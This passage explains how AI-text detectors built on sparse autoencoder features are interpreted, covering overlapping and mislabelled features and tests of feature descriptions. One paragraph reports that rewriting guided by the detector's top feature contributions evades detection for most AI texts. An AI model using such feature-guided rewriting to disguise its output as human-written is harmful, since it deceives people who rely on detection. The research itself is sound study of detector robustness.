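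Concept features can also overlap. In the adapted version, two of the top human features for general text come from the same layer and have the same description, newline characters in scientific or technical text. They contribute −0.84 and −0.66 on average, and two similar features from a later layer contribute −0.47 and −0.35. In a document where all four contribute these amounts, newlines contribute −2.32 in total, which is larger in magnitude than the top-ranked human feature's −1.56.

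Related features can also have opposite signs. In the version built on the neural detector, one feature for "such as" contributes +0.49 on average and another contributes −1.23, and the phrase appears in the lists for both AI and human writing. A feature for "such" contributes +0.30. If a document activates all three at these levels, together they lower the score by 0.44. As with "not good" and its separate words, the contributions have to be added to find the phrase's effect.

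The published lists show this overlap. Retraining could move weight from one near-duplicate to another, though this is an inference from the earlier lasso results, not a finding about this detector. The features may also change between runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose that, according to its title, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two runs could therefore produce different rankings even before the L1 penalty is applied.

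A concept can also split into several narrower features, or a narrow feature can replace a broader one in some cases. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for praise and another for "superb", and the praise feature is inactive whenever the "superb" feature is active. The praise feature's weight then applies only to praise without "superb", and the feature's description probably wouldn't mention this exception.

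### When the description is wrong

Readers can at least tell which word a weight belongs to, but a concept's weight belongs to a pattern of activations, and the concept's description is a guess about that pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A classifier could give this feature a reasonable weight, and the description would still explain that weight incorrectly.

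The AI-text detector has similar errors, even among features with description scores above 0.85. It correctly labelled an AI-written interpretation of a newborn's blood tests, mainly because of a feature that contributed +2.10. That feature's description referred to phrases that AI models use when declining personal questions, but the text contained no refusal, and the feature was active on "Please note that". The explanation for a human-written review of a machine-learning paper listed words for medical professions and actions of fictional characters. So a high average score does not guarantee that a description fits a particular document.

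One reason an overly broad description can score well is that the test documents may lack counterexamples. If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, a feature for "Hello Tom" can be described as "Tom" and get a perfect score. Dugan and colleagues informally checked a subset of descriptions by turning them into search patterns. About half matched the feature almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

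They also tested whether changing the described property had the expected effect. Gemini rewrote documents to remove one feature at a time, using only its description, and the researchers compared the change in score with the feature's contribution. The rank correlation across features was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general text, partly because a rewrite can rarely remove features such as full stops. In one of the peer-review detectors, the correlation rose from 0.78 for features with the lowest description scores to 0.87 for those with the highest, which supports filtering features by description score.

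Longer lists of features also helped evade detection. On general text, up to three rounds of rewriting guided by the 20 largest contributions changed the label of 53% to 63% of detected AI texts, compared with 5% to 9% after a plain request to sound human. For the version adapted to peer reviews, three rounds changed only about 20%, because its evidence was spread over about 150 features. A short list can therefore be accurate but omit most of what determines the label.

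Even a correct description of a feature covers only when it is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) argues that such a description does not reveal what would change inside the language model if the feature were switched off. This matters less for the final linear classifier, whose weights give each feature's exact effect on the score. But it means the explanation covers the new classifier, not the neural detector the features came from.

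Reading the passages that activate a feature helps check its description, but short excerpts may not be enough. Some of the five doctoral students who tried the tool by Kerrigan and colleagues could not work out what certain features represented, and others wanted to see the whole text. The tool can rank features by, among other things, the classifier's error rate on the texts that activate them, but it does not rank them by weight. Ranking by error rate can point to possible faults, but it does not show that a feature caused the errors.
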